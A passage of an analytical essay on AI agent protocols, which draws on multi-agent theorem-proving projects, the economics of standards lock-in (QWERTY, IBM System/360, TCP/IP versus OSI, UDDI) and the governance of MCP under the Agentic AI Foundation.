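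The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built for formalising mathematics. It stored the statements in a graph that showed how each depended on others, so an agent could see what to prove next. So the team did need specialised software, but to organise the work.

A second team, Martin and colleagues (2026), ran 1,000 copies of an early version of Fable 5.2, with one as lead and 999 as helpers, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Apart from Lean and its library, the agents had only general-purpose tools, including a command line, a file editor and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. They reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a proof a seventh as long. At the $40 per million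 output tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), two billion tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting input.

Martin and colleagues helped the second team by giving it 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the comparison exaggerates how much the newer model improved on the older one. Still, a general model with an ordinary database had largely replaced a purpose-built platform, much as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

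The Fermat project's size is also striking because Kim and colleagues had found that each agent could do very little reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Those teams had a fixed budget, and their members often had to exchange messages. In the Fermat project, a helper could prove one statement without consulting the other 998 helpers, and Lean rejected invalid proofs before anyone built on them. A very large team can work when its tasks are loosely connected and its results can be checked reliably.

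Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller example from software. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work cost $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel.

These cases show that a team can divide its labour without having any specialists. A developer can move a general model from algebra to geometry, while an algebra specialist is no use once the algebra is finished. Copies of one model also need an interoperability standard less, since their developer controls all of them and can give them the same database. The cases don't show that specialists would have done worse. Anthropic ran all three projects with its own models, which it sells, and none included a team of specialists for comparison.

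FormaTheoria, built by researchers at Tsinghua University, fits the pattern less clearly. It has separate stages for searching the literature, translating it, constructing proofs and reviewing them. Han Yangmei (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that it produced more than 994,000 lines of code and formalised four major theorems in about seven months. Running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times faster. But separate stages can run on the same model, so the design doesn't by itself show that specialised models did better.

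AxiomProver, made by the startup Axiom Math, is the best candidate for a success by a specialised system. The company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* calls it an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", which could mean a mixture of models or many copies of one. It solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a famously hard university mathematics competition, before the contest ended, and the other four in the following days. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted articles containing proofs from Axiom's technology by May 2026.

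Axiom's largest project, bigger than the Fermat proof, was to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines. The agents began with a blueprint, a map of statements from 139 papers and books, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

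Axiom's success suggests that a company that specializes in one field can still compete at the top of it. But it is weak evidence for combining services through a protocol, because one company ran the agents and planned and directed their work. In Christensen's terms, that is closer to an integrated product than to a market for separate components.

The proof checker was the only narrow system that all the mathematics projects relied on. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel (2026) describes using Claude to formalise a recent result in financial mathematics with Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit, then Claude Opus 5 continued from its notes and plans. They produced more than 100,000 lines in three weeks. Both were general models, and they reached Isabelle through MCP.

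## Why some technical standards won and others failed

A protocol can change what companies build only if they adopt it, and many well-designed protocols have attracted almost no users. Long before MCP, engineers tried to use common standards to help software services find one another and work together, but those standards were little used. Their failure and the success of some less ambitious standards suggest what a protocol for narrow AI services would need.

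### A small model of adoption

A standard's value to a user comes from its own quality, such as speed or reliability, and from the network effect, which is the gain each user gets when more people use the standard.

Suppose 100 companies use an old standard with a quality of 10, and each company gains 0.1 for every company on its standard, including itself. The old standard is then worth 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 to each of them. Now suppose a new standard has a quality of 14. If all 100 companies moved to it, each would get 24. But a company that moved alone would get only 14.1, so nobody wants to go first.

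If *k* companies move together, the new standard is worth 14 + 0.1*k* to them, and the old one is worth 20 − 0.1*k* to the companies that stay. The new standard is worth more only if more than 30 companies move.

| Companies that move | Value of the old standard to those that stay | Value of the new standard to those that move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 14.1 |
| 30 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 31 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
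| 61 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| 100 | (nobody stays) | 24.0 |

Once 31 companies have moved, the rest have a reason to follow. But those 31 have dropped from 20 to 17.1, and they won't be better off than before until more than 60 have moved. To move first, they need either confidence that others will follow or a benefit that doesn't depend on the others.

Economists call this lock-in, a state in which switching to another standard costs more than any single user would gain. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user gains by switching alone, even though all of them might gain by switching together.

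Switching usually costs money too. If each company had to spend 2 to move, more than 40 would have to move together instead of more than 30. If each had to spend more than 4, the move wouldn't be worth making even if everybody moved. Adapters make switching easier. If a company could adopt the new standard and still reach everyone on the old one, it would get 24 straight away, so it would gain by moving alone as long as the adapter cost less than 4.

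The model also shows why safety is a weak reason for companies to adopt a standard. Suppose 5 of the new standard's 14 points for quality came from benefits to the public, such as a lower risk of losing control of AI. The companies would count only the other 9 points and would prefer the old standard even if they could all switch at once.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known argument about lock-in concerns the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the letters on an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and Remington began producing the machine in 1873. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) pointed out that the layout's early lead was tiny, with probably little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters with a more sensible layout and no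 typebars to jam, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY anyway.

David attributed this to typists. A typewriter was most useful to a business that could hire a typist who knew the machine's layout. Each typist who learned QWERTY therefore made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each purchase made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's layout was becoming cheap, so manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

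David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn. Whoever draws a red ball puts it back with another red one, which makes red more likely next time. If this feedback is strong enough, nearly all the balls end up one colour, but nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be. David thought the feedback had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

His evidence that it was the wrong system came largely from the US Navy. In the 1940s, the Navy tested a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s and reported that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of work.

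In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular version of the argument in *Reason*, describes how they tracked down a Navy report on retraining typists. In the report, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved by 75%, while 18 who practised on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average over its first four tests with its average over its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. A later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had run the experiment himself.

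Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. Strong then gave them more training alongside ten similar typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

This is good evidence that experienced typists shouldn't switch, although it comes from only 20 people. It is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Dvorak's estimated advantage is a few percent in studies of hand and finger movements, but 15% to 20% according to some reviewers of typing research.

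In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) objected to the sceptics' common argument that businesses would have switched if a better layout existed. He considered this circular, because the most profitable choice for one business, given what everyone else already uses, may not be the best for everyone. He also asked why only the critics of markets should have to prove how large the losses are. The model supports his first point, since no company in it gains by moving alone, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was a costly mistake.

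The newest research challenges the idea that QWERTY was an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Sholes placed typebars side by side only if their letters rarely occur together in English. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (about 145,000 words), letters on neighbouring typebars occur together only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times if the same machine used Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore an excellent design for the first typewriters. Galbraith and Kay think it has lasted because it is still a good layout, not because of lock-in, but their test of this is fairly thin, since it only counts how often typists would alternate hands on the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triples.

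Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, notes that the dispute over QWERTY is about a strict form of lock-in, in which the outcome is regrettable and somebody could have avoided it at the time. Nobody has shown convincingly that QWERTY meets that test. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also looked for lock-in to inferior products in experimental markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a few people in a laboratory can coordinate a switch more easily than thousands of companies can.

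QWERTY shows at most that an early standard can survive a slightly better rival for a century. That could still matter for AI, because two protocols might be about equally useful to their users but have very different effects on what developers build. But QWERTY lasted because typists had memorized it, and AI protocols may be easier to switch because developers can write adapters between them.

### IBM and the specialists

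In the early 1960s, a company that outgrew its computer often had to rewrite its programs for the next one. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) quotes Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School, who called supporting older systems "a problem of nightmarish proportions". IBM's solution was System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs.

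IBM's designers decided in advance how the processors, disk drives, tape drives and printers would fit together. Baldwin and Clark call such decisions design rules. Once everyone followed them, a team could improve the disk drive without consulting the people who made the printer.

*Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) illustrates the benefit of fixed interfaces with a computer made of four parts. A new design for each part has an even chance of being worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If the parts depend on one another, the customer has to take all four new designs or none, whereas fixed interfaces let the customer keep the improvements and reject the rest.

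With separate parts, the average gain is $10 per part, or $40 in total, compared with $15 for an all-or-nothing choice (a 1 in 16 chance of gaining $80 and a 4 in 16 chance of gaining $40). Separate parts also let more people try. If five firms each redesigned every part, the chance of at least one improvement to a given part would be 31 in 32, and the average total gain would rise to $77.50.

IBM meant to keep this benefit to itself and sell customers the whole system. But its interfaces were simple, many employees knew them, and IBM couldn't patent them because little in them was new. Other firms began selling disk drives and memory that plugged into IBM's computers through the interfaces IBM had designed for its own equipment. These products were always cheaper than IBM's and often faster. IBM changed its prices, contracts and interfaces in response, and sued some of the firms. The courts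 mostly upheld IBM's claims but awarded little in damages, and by then many of the firms had established themselves.

By Baldwin and Clark's count, more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry by 1980, and 80% of them made modules, not whole systems. IBM then used many outside suppliers for its personal computer and kept only one important part to itself, the built-in software that starts the machine. Competitors copied that software, and IBM lost much of the market. By 2000, the large companies that made everything themselves had almost disappeared from the industry.

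The IBM case is the best historical evidence that an interface can change who builds what. It supports the hope that a small firm with one excellent AI service could compete if the interface were open. It also shows that the company that designs an interface may have little control over the result. IBM owned the design rules and opposed the specialists, but still lost business to them.

But the specialists didn't make computers less general. IBM designed System/360 to serve both scientists and businesses, which had tended to buy different machines. A disk drive does only one job, but cheaper and better disk drives made general-purpose computers more attractive. If MCP has a similar effect, narrow services from thousands of firms will help general agents sell better.

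Baldwin's analysis gives another reason to expect an open interface to help general agents more than chains of narrow services. Every step in a production line has to work, so one unreliable step holds back the whole line, and it helps to have a single manager who can fix it. In a platform (a core product with optional additions), customers can ignore a bad addition, so it helps to have many suppliers. A chain of eight narrow services that processes an insurance claim is more like a production line, while a general agent with a choice of tools is more like a platform.

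Specialisation also did not extend inside the chip. Baldwin notes that as circuits shrank, makers packed more of them into each chip, which became a larger and more complex module even as the industry around it split up. General AI models have likewise absorbed many separate tasks, while outside firms supply the tools.

### The official standard that lost

By the 1970s, computers from different makers needed a common way to exchange data. Two sets of rules competed to provide one. TCP/IP, which the internet still uses, came from the American researchers Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn and had the support of ARPA, the US military's research agency. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) came from ISO, the international standards body.

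The historian Andrew Russell describes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013) how OSI won the support of nearly everybody who seemed to matter. British computer companies proposed it in 1977, partly to weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies. General Motors wanted it because its dozens of factories and hundreds of suppliers had incompatible computers. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet protocols, which they regarded as non-standard American technology. Even the US Department of Commerce decided in 1988 that, after August 1990, federal agencies should buy only computers that followed OSI.

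But OSI took too long. Each of its standards had to pass through four stages of approval, and anybody with an interest could take part. IBM's representatives skilfully exploited disagreements among the other delegates. Computer scientists wanted a network to send each packet of data separately, while telephone engineers wanted it to set up a connection first, as for a phone call. The delegates included both methods, which made OSI larger and more complicated. In 1989, one of its advocates received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

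TCP/IP was less complete than OSI, but people could use it. ARPA had paid researchers to add it to popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Companies could implement TCP/IP for free, whereas they had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. By the mid-1990s, TCP/IP had become the de facto standard.

Noel Chiappa, an early internet engineer, considers Russell's account accurate but too focused on committees. Chiappa (2013), in *[ih] Fwd* argues that TCP/IP's head start was "really a Big Deal" because people can communicate with more people on a larger network. This is the network effect again, and by the late 1980s it had probably become as important as the free code.

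Official support helped TCP/IP too. ARPA stopped supporting its network's older protocol on 1 January 1983, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. In terms of the model, ARPA moved all 100 users at once. It could do this because it controlled the network, which was still small, and because the software was ready. The Department of Commerce, by contrast, controlled only what agencies bought, and it was promoting a standard harder to use than its rival.

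The internet later provided better evidence of lock-in than the keyboard did. TCP/IP's original addressing scheme allows only about four billion addresses. The internet's engineers defined a replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but it carried only about 1% of traffic in 2013. An adapter called network address translation had made the old standard last longer by letting many computers share one address. Whoever installs it benefits immediately, even if no one else does the same. IPv6 use has since grown a great deal, but only after the case for it had been obvious for decades.

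An earlier attempt to solve the problem failed in 1992, when some of the internet's leaders recommended a protocol from OSI and engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), in *[ih] Fwd*, who helped oversee the internet's standards at the time, replies that the protocol had a reasonable chance and that engineers were angry because their leaders had chosen it before the community finished comparing the options.

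TCP/IP changed who could build network services. Telephone companies had expected to run data networks much as they ran telephone networks. But the internet carried packets whatever they were for, so Tim Berners-Lee could release the World Wide Web in 1991 without telephone companies having to add anything to their networks. TCP/IP did not favour any particular kind of service, however. The same protocols carried email, online shopping, films and eventually AI agents' traffic.

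### Two agent languages and a directory

The closest precedents for MCP and A2A date from the 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers and companies tried to make software services combine automatically.

Researchers funded by the US military created the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) in the early 1990s. Each message specified an action, such as "ask", "tell" or "subscribe", along with the sender, the receiver, and the content's language and vocabulary. A program that needed a share price could send an "ask" message to a program that tracked the stock market. Programs could also "advertise" the requests they could answer, and a program called a facilitator could match requests to those programs. Drexler's coordinating service and A2A's agent cards do similar jobs.

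KQML's weakness was that its actions had no precise agreed meaning. Teams interpreted them differently and added their own, so two programs that both used KQML often couldn't communicate.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and universities formed in 1996, developed an agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, that defined 22 actions in formal logic. For example, to "inform" another program of something, a program had to believe it and intend the other program to believe it too. The definitions were precise, but nobody could look inside another company's program to find out what it believed. A conformance test could therefore check a message's format but not whether the sender had met the definition.

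Programs also needed a shared vocabulary for each subject. A hotel's program and a travel agency's program might both use the word "price" when only one of them included tax. People had to settle thousands of such details before the programs could work together, and had to start again for each new subject. A later column in Communications of the ACM raises the question of whether today's independent AI systems likewise need a more precise way to exchange information, because natural language is ambiguous.

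The agent communication language FIPA-ACL failed even though working code was available. Telecom Italia released JADE, a free toolkit for building agents that used the language, and researchers around the world adopted it. But there were few commercial agents to communicate with, so a company that adopted the language gained very little. Most companies that wanted their software to communicate used the web instead.

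In 2000, IBM, Microsoft and Ariba, a maker of purchasing software, launched Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), a standard for directories of online services. The directories were meant to help companies find and combine services over the web. A company that needed shipping quotes, for example, would search a public directory, find a supplier and download a technical description of its service. Supporters hoped that programs would eventually do all this themselves.

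UDDI had powerful sponsors and working software, and its public directory collected about 50,000 entries. But IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the directory in 2006, saying it had served its purpose as a demonstration. Some companies used UDDI internally, but few wanted to find suppliers that way. A directory entry showed how to format a request, but not whether the supplier was honest, whether its service would still exist in a year or who would pay if it failed. Programmers still had to read the documentation and write code for each service, and by 2006 they could find services just as easily with a search engine.

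These failures suggest that a standard for combining services will not by itself create a market for the combinations. Narrow online services became a large business, but mostly without a common directory or agent language. Stripe sells payment processing and Twilio sells text messaging, each through its own interface, and programmers write the code that connects them. A market for narrow services can therefore grow without a shared protocol if each service is valuable enough to justify the work of connecting it.

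### How MCP compares

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) draws on case studies to explain why some protocols succeed. It was published by the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical development, and it concludes that two conditions matter most for initial success. The protocol must meet a real need, and early adopters must benefit even if few others have joined. Among similar protocols, free code and an open specification can determine which one wins. Good technical design has little effect on initial success, though it can help a protocol last.

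The failure of the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), a specialised way to bring online services to mobile phones, is particularly relevant to narrow AI services. WAP required royalties for two patents and gave users a poor experience, and new sites often needed a phone company's cooperation to join. It lost to the ordinary web, which was more general and easier to join.

The cases in this history differ in much the way Thaler and Aboba would expect:

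| Standard | Working code | Cost of joining | Large early user |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360's interfaces | In IBM's own machines | Low for firms that knew the interfaces | IBM's customers |
| TCP/IP | Free with Unix | Low | ARPA and its contractors |
| OSI | Late | High | Governments, mostly through buying rules |
| KQML and FIPA-ACL | Free, mainly for research | High, because of shared vocabularies | None outside research |
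| UDDI | Available from its sponsors | Moderate, with little return | Its sponsors |
| MCP | Free at launch | Low | Claude, then ChatGPT |

MCP meets all these conditions. Anthropic released it with free code, support in its Claude desktop app and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. A developer who wrote a new server could use it with Claude the same day, even if nobody else adopted the protocol. OpenAI announced support within a few months.

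MCP's timing was also far better than KQML's. By late 2024, language models could choose tools and fill in their arguments well enough to be useful. They could also read descriptions in ordinary language, so developers didn't have to agree on a formal vocabulary for every subject. A model may still misunderstand whether a price includes tax, but it can often work this out from the description or ask. This ability to interpret descriptions is largely why MCP succeeded where the agent languages had failed. A similar protocol for narrow programs might still have needed the shared vocabularies.

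MCP's success doesn't mean that other agent protocols will succeed. A2A is useful only when there is an agent on each side and a reason for one to delegate work to the other, so a company that adopts it early may gain little. People from Microsoft, Google and the AI company Hugging Face have written a new protocol, Agentic Resource Discovery, that takes up UDDI's old task of helping programs find services. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) describes it along with at least half a dozen other agent protocols, and quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who called the situation a "land grab". Whoever controls how agents find services could influence which services they find, so a discovery protocol may be able to favour narrow services more than MCP can. UDDI's history suggests that such a protocol would also have to show customers which suppliers they can trust.

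It is too early to say how long MCP will last. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging that a protocol has failed, and MCP is only two years old. Lock-in may be weaker than it was for typewriters or internet addresses, because a server can support two protocols at once and AI can write much of the adapter code. That gives a rival protocol for narrow services a chance, but also makes it easier for developers to leave that protocol if they dislike its limits.

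The model also leaves out differences in company size. If a few AI products make most of the calls to outside tools, their owners could agree to move well over 30% of use to a new standard. But most of the likely owners, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell general agents, so they have little reason to adopt a protocol that would make those agents less attractive.

Supporters of narrow services could avoid a mass switch to a new standard by adding to MCP instead of replacing it. For example, an optional extension could let a server prove that it had passed an independent test for one bounded task, such as reading children's X-rays. A hospital could benefit from that proof even if no other buyer asked for it, and servers without the extension would keep working. But a general agent could also use the certified server unless the extension restricted who could call it. Such a restriction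 would burden the agent's maker for the benefit of other people. Thaler and Aboba found a similar mismatch in multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers across the internet. Multicast required changes to the network's routers but mainly benefited application makers, and it never spread widely between networks.

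## Who writes the standards and whose aims they carry

Anyone who wanted MCP to favour narrow services would have to persuade the people who decide what goes into it. Standards bodies differ greatly in who makes such decisions. In some, one engineer with a good argument can hold up a proposal that large companies want, while in others only companies or countries can vote.

### Four kinds of standards body

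The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP and most of the internet's other core protocols, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. A chair judges, without a vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which means it has dealt with every serious objection, even if it hasn't accepted them all. Five people who have found a real technical problem can therefore hold up a proposal that a hundred others support. A steering group of senior engineers then reviews the result, and anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal.

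The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, develops standards for the web. Its members are companies, universities and charities, which pay fees based on their size and country. Each member has one representative in the final review of a specification, and the specification's supporters must show that it works in real software. For most of the W3C's history, Berners-Lee ruled on formal objections, but a council has done so since 2023.

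ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. A draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A charity or a small company has to work through its national body. A standard often takes about three years.

The fourth kind is a foundation funded by companies. Its board typically decides how to spend the members' money and which projects to accept, while each project's maintainers, who look after its code and documents, decide technical questions. The Linux Foundation runs many projects this way, now including MCP and A2A.

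A charity that could spare one engineer would find it easiest to join the IETF's work and easiest to get a vote at the W3C. In a company-funded foundation, the charity's influence would depend mainly on whether the maintainers liked its ideas.

### Members of the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. Its founders were Anthropic, OpenAI and Block, the company behind Square and Cash App. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP); Block contributed goose, an open-source agent; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how to work on a particular piece of software. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined them as Platinum members, according to the founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

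The Agentic AI Foundation has four tiers of membership. The dues below are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a board seat that Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can nominate people for committees |
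| Associate (non-profits, universities and governments) | None | No vote and no board seat |

The foundation had 190 members by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Consumer Reports and the US Army among the new Associates, so neither has a vote.

Platinum members also control which projects the foundation accepts. Each has one representative on the Technical Committee, as the board's chair, David Nalley of AWS, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Under the Agentic AI Foundation's application rules, a new project needs votes from more than half the committee (at least five of the eight members) and then the board's approval. Five of the eight Platinum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) sell general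 models or agents. They compete fiercely and may seldom vote together, but they would share a reason to vote against a protocol designed to reduce demand for general agents.

The foundation also has seven working groups, which make proposals to the board and the committee. One covers governance, risk and regulation. Another, on identity and trust, is looking at how agents can act for themselves while keeping a person involved. Members of every tier can take part, so these groups are probably the best route for an outsider with a safety proposal. But Pineda (2026) reports in *A Stronger Voice* that even paying members with strong views on standards found the route to contributing "foggy".

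### How a change to MCP wins approval

Maintainers, not the board, write MCP. Anthropic kept the existing system of maintainers when it gave the protocol away, according to *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Under MCP's governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat. One reason for these rules, according to the proposal that introduced them, was to "prevent capture by any single organization".

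The rules still leave Anthropic's employees with a great deal of power. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's appointment in April. The other six Core Maintainers include Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Clare Liguori of AWS and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. No company can demand a seat, but the rules don't limit how many maintainers one company can employ.

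Suppose a consumer group wanted to turn MCP's advice on user consent into a requirement. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, it would need a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which goes through these stages:

1. The group takes the idea to the working group that covers the subject and persuades it to act as sponsor. Ideas outside the project's published priorities face a longer queue and a higher bar.
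2. It writes the proposal and builds a working prototype. A design document without code isn't enough.
3. The Core Maintainers review the proposal. They consider the prototype, the benefit to people who use MCP, support in the community, and the fit with the project's plans and design principles.
4. They vote over seven days. More than half of all Core Maintainers, including the two Lead Maintainers, must vote in favour, so the proposal needs five votes out of eight. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.
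5. Somebody writes a conformance test. It has to cover every "MUST" and "SHOULD" in the proposal or record why it leaves one out.

The last stage would be difficult for a rule on consent, because servers can't always tell whether a person approved a call. The sponsor might have to list the rule as an exception, and then nobody would check whether it was followed.

Every proposal has to discuss its effect on security, even if there is none, but not its effect on how much freedom agents have or on the kinds of AI that companies build. The maintainers could count these effects as a benefit to users, but they don't have to.

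An optional extension would be easier to introduce, and the guidelines encourage people to try one first, but it needs the same majority to become official. Changing the decision rules would be harder still. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, two-thirds of the Core Maintainers have to approve it, and the Linux Foundation's project company has to agree.

### Neutral between companies

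The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes itself as neutral, and its founders say it will act in the public interest. By this they mostly mean that no supplier should control the standards. OpenAI (2025) described the foundation's role as looking after shared infrastructure as agents move "from experimentation into real-world production". In an announcement on the AAIF website, the foundation's Executive Director looks forward to an "Internet of Agents", in which autonomous agents work together across boundaries. A foundation with that goal can treat Google and Anthropic fairly without being neutral about whether the world should have more agents.

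None of these statements lists limiting agents' autonomy or generality as an aim. The foundation's membership page mentions a charter but doesn't reproduce it, so it is unclear whether the charter adds anything on the subject. It would be surprising if it did, since charters of this kind mainly deal with money and governance. A similar fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" in support of open-source and open-standards projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*.

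The AAIF accepted A2A in August 2026 at its Growth stage, which at the time required successful use "in production at a wide scale". In its announcement, the A2A project emphasised that the move would protect the protocol from control by a single vendor. The foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP, so anyone who hoped to use one against the other would be dealing with the same board.

A newer entry route, the Sandbox stage for young projects, might suit supporters of narrow services better. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, explains in *Catch Them Early* (2026) that a project can enter with working code, an active maintainer and either some outside interest or a credible case that its protocol is needed. A protocol for certifying narrow services could plausibly qualify. But it would get no funding or marketing, and it would have twelve months to apply for the Growth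 stage. To move up, it would need two unaffiliated organisations using it in production and contributions from at least two organisations over six months, which a hospital group and an insurer might be enough to provide.

### The Interoperable Context letter

On 7 December 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, published an open letter called Interoperable Context (2026). They want users to be able to take their "context" from one agent to another, including their habits, trusted sources and ways of working. A company that changed agents could then keep its instructions, documents and skills instead of recreating them.

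The four companies promise to adopt and extend existing standards and to develop new ones where none exist. They name MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as foundations, but not A2A. Anthropic and Google did not sign. The letter sets no timetable and creates no governing body, although other companies can ask to join a working group. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达、OpenAI、微软联手组建联盟，打破AI智能体之间的数据壁垒* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, notes that developers can make their products more compatible without joining the alliance.

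This could help specialised services. Suppose a law firm has spent a year teaching a general agent how it likes contracts drafted. If the firm can easily move its templates and instructions, it can try a specialised drafting service for an afternoon and lose little if the service disappoints. The letter mentions choosing different tools for different tasks. But the firm could just as easily move to another general agent, and the companies express no preference between general agents and specialised services.

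They also make a large exception. They write that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay within one agent, and that providers may need to protect information about their models. There are good privacy reasons for this, but a personal agent learns much of what it knows about its user from conversations, so the exception would preserve some of the lock-in that makes people reluctant to leave a general agent.

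### What public bodies are doing

Governments have mostly left the message formats to industry. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols, along with research into agents' security and identity. NIST wants people to adopt agents with confidence, an aim close to the AAIF's. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, and official backing can achieve little when a rival standard is easier to use, as happened when the US government supported OSI.

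Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence doesn't mean the IETF supports it. One such draft, *AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol* (Cui, 2026), proposes a public directory where agents register what they can do. A client could search it by category, or in ordinary language if the directory supports that, much as Drexler imagined matching tasks to services. The draft's main example is a translator between Chinese and English that offers a single operation with precisely described input and output.

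That is about as narrow as a service can be, but Cui's format would also let a general-purpose language model register in the same directory with one broad operation called "generate". The stated goal is to help people build multi-agent systems. The February 2026 version was only a working document, due to expire that August.

The W3C's work is also at an early stage. Its community groups are open to non-members, but what they publish is not an official standard. One such group has discussed protocols for agents since 2025. Another has developed WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. An early explanation of WebMCP lists fully autonomous agents, working without human oversight, among the uses the design is not meant for. This is the closest thing to a stated limit on autonomy in current agent standards. It describes the designers' intent but doesn't stop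 anyone from using the tools in other ways.

European standards have more legal force. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act, on subjects including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The work has run well past its original deadline of April 2025. These standards cover what a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must do, and not how it exchanges messages. A general agent and a narrow service that did the same hiring work would face much the same rules. The Act puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it does so directly rather than through a protocol.

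Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have published a set of Agent Collaboration Protocols that cover how agents register, find one another, exchange messages and use tools. Chinese standards bodies have also been working on national standards for similar functions. Like A2A, these efforts are meant to let agents from different makers work together.

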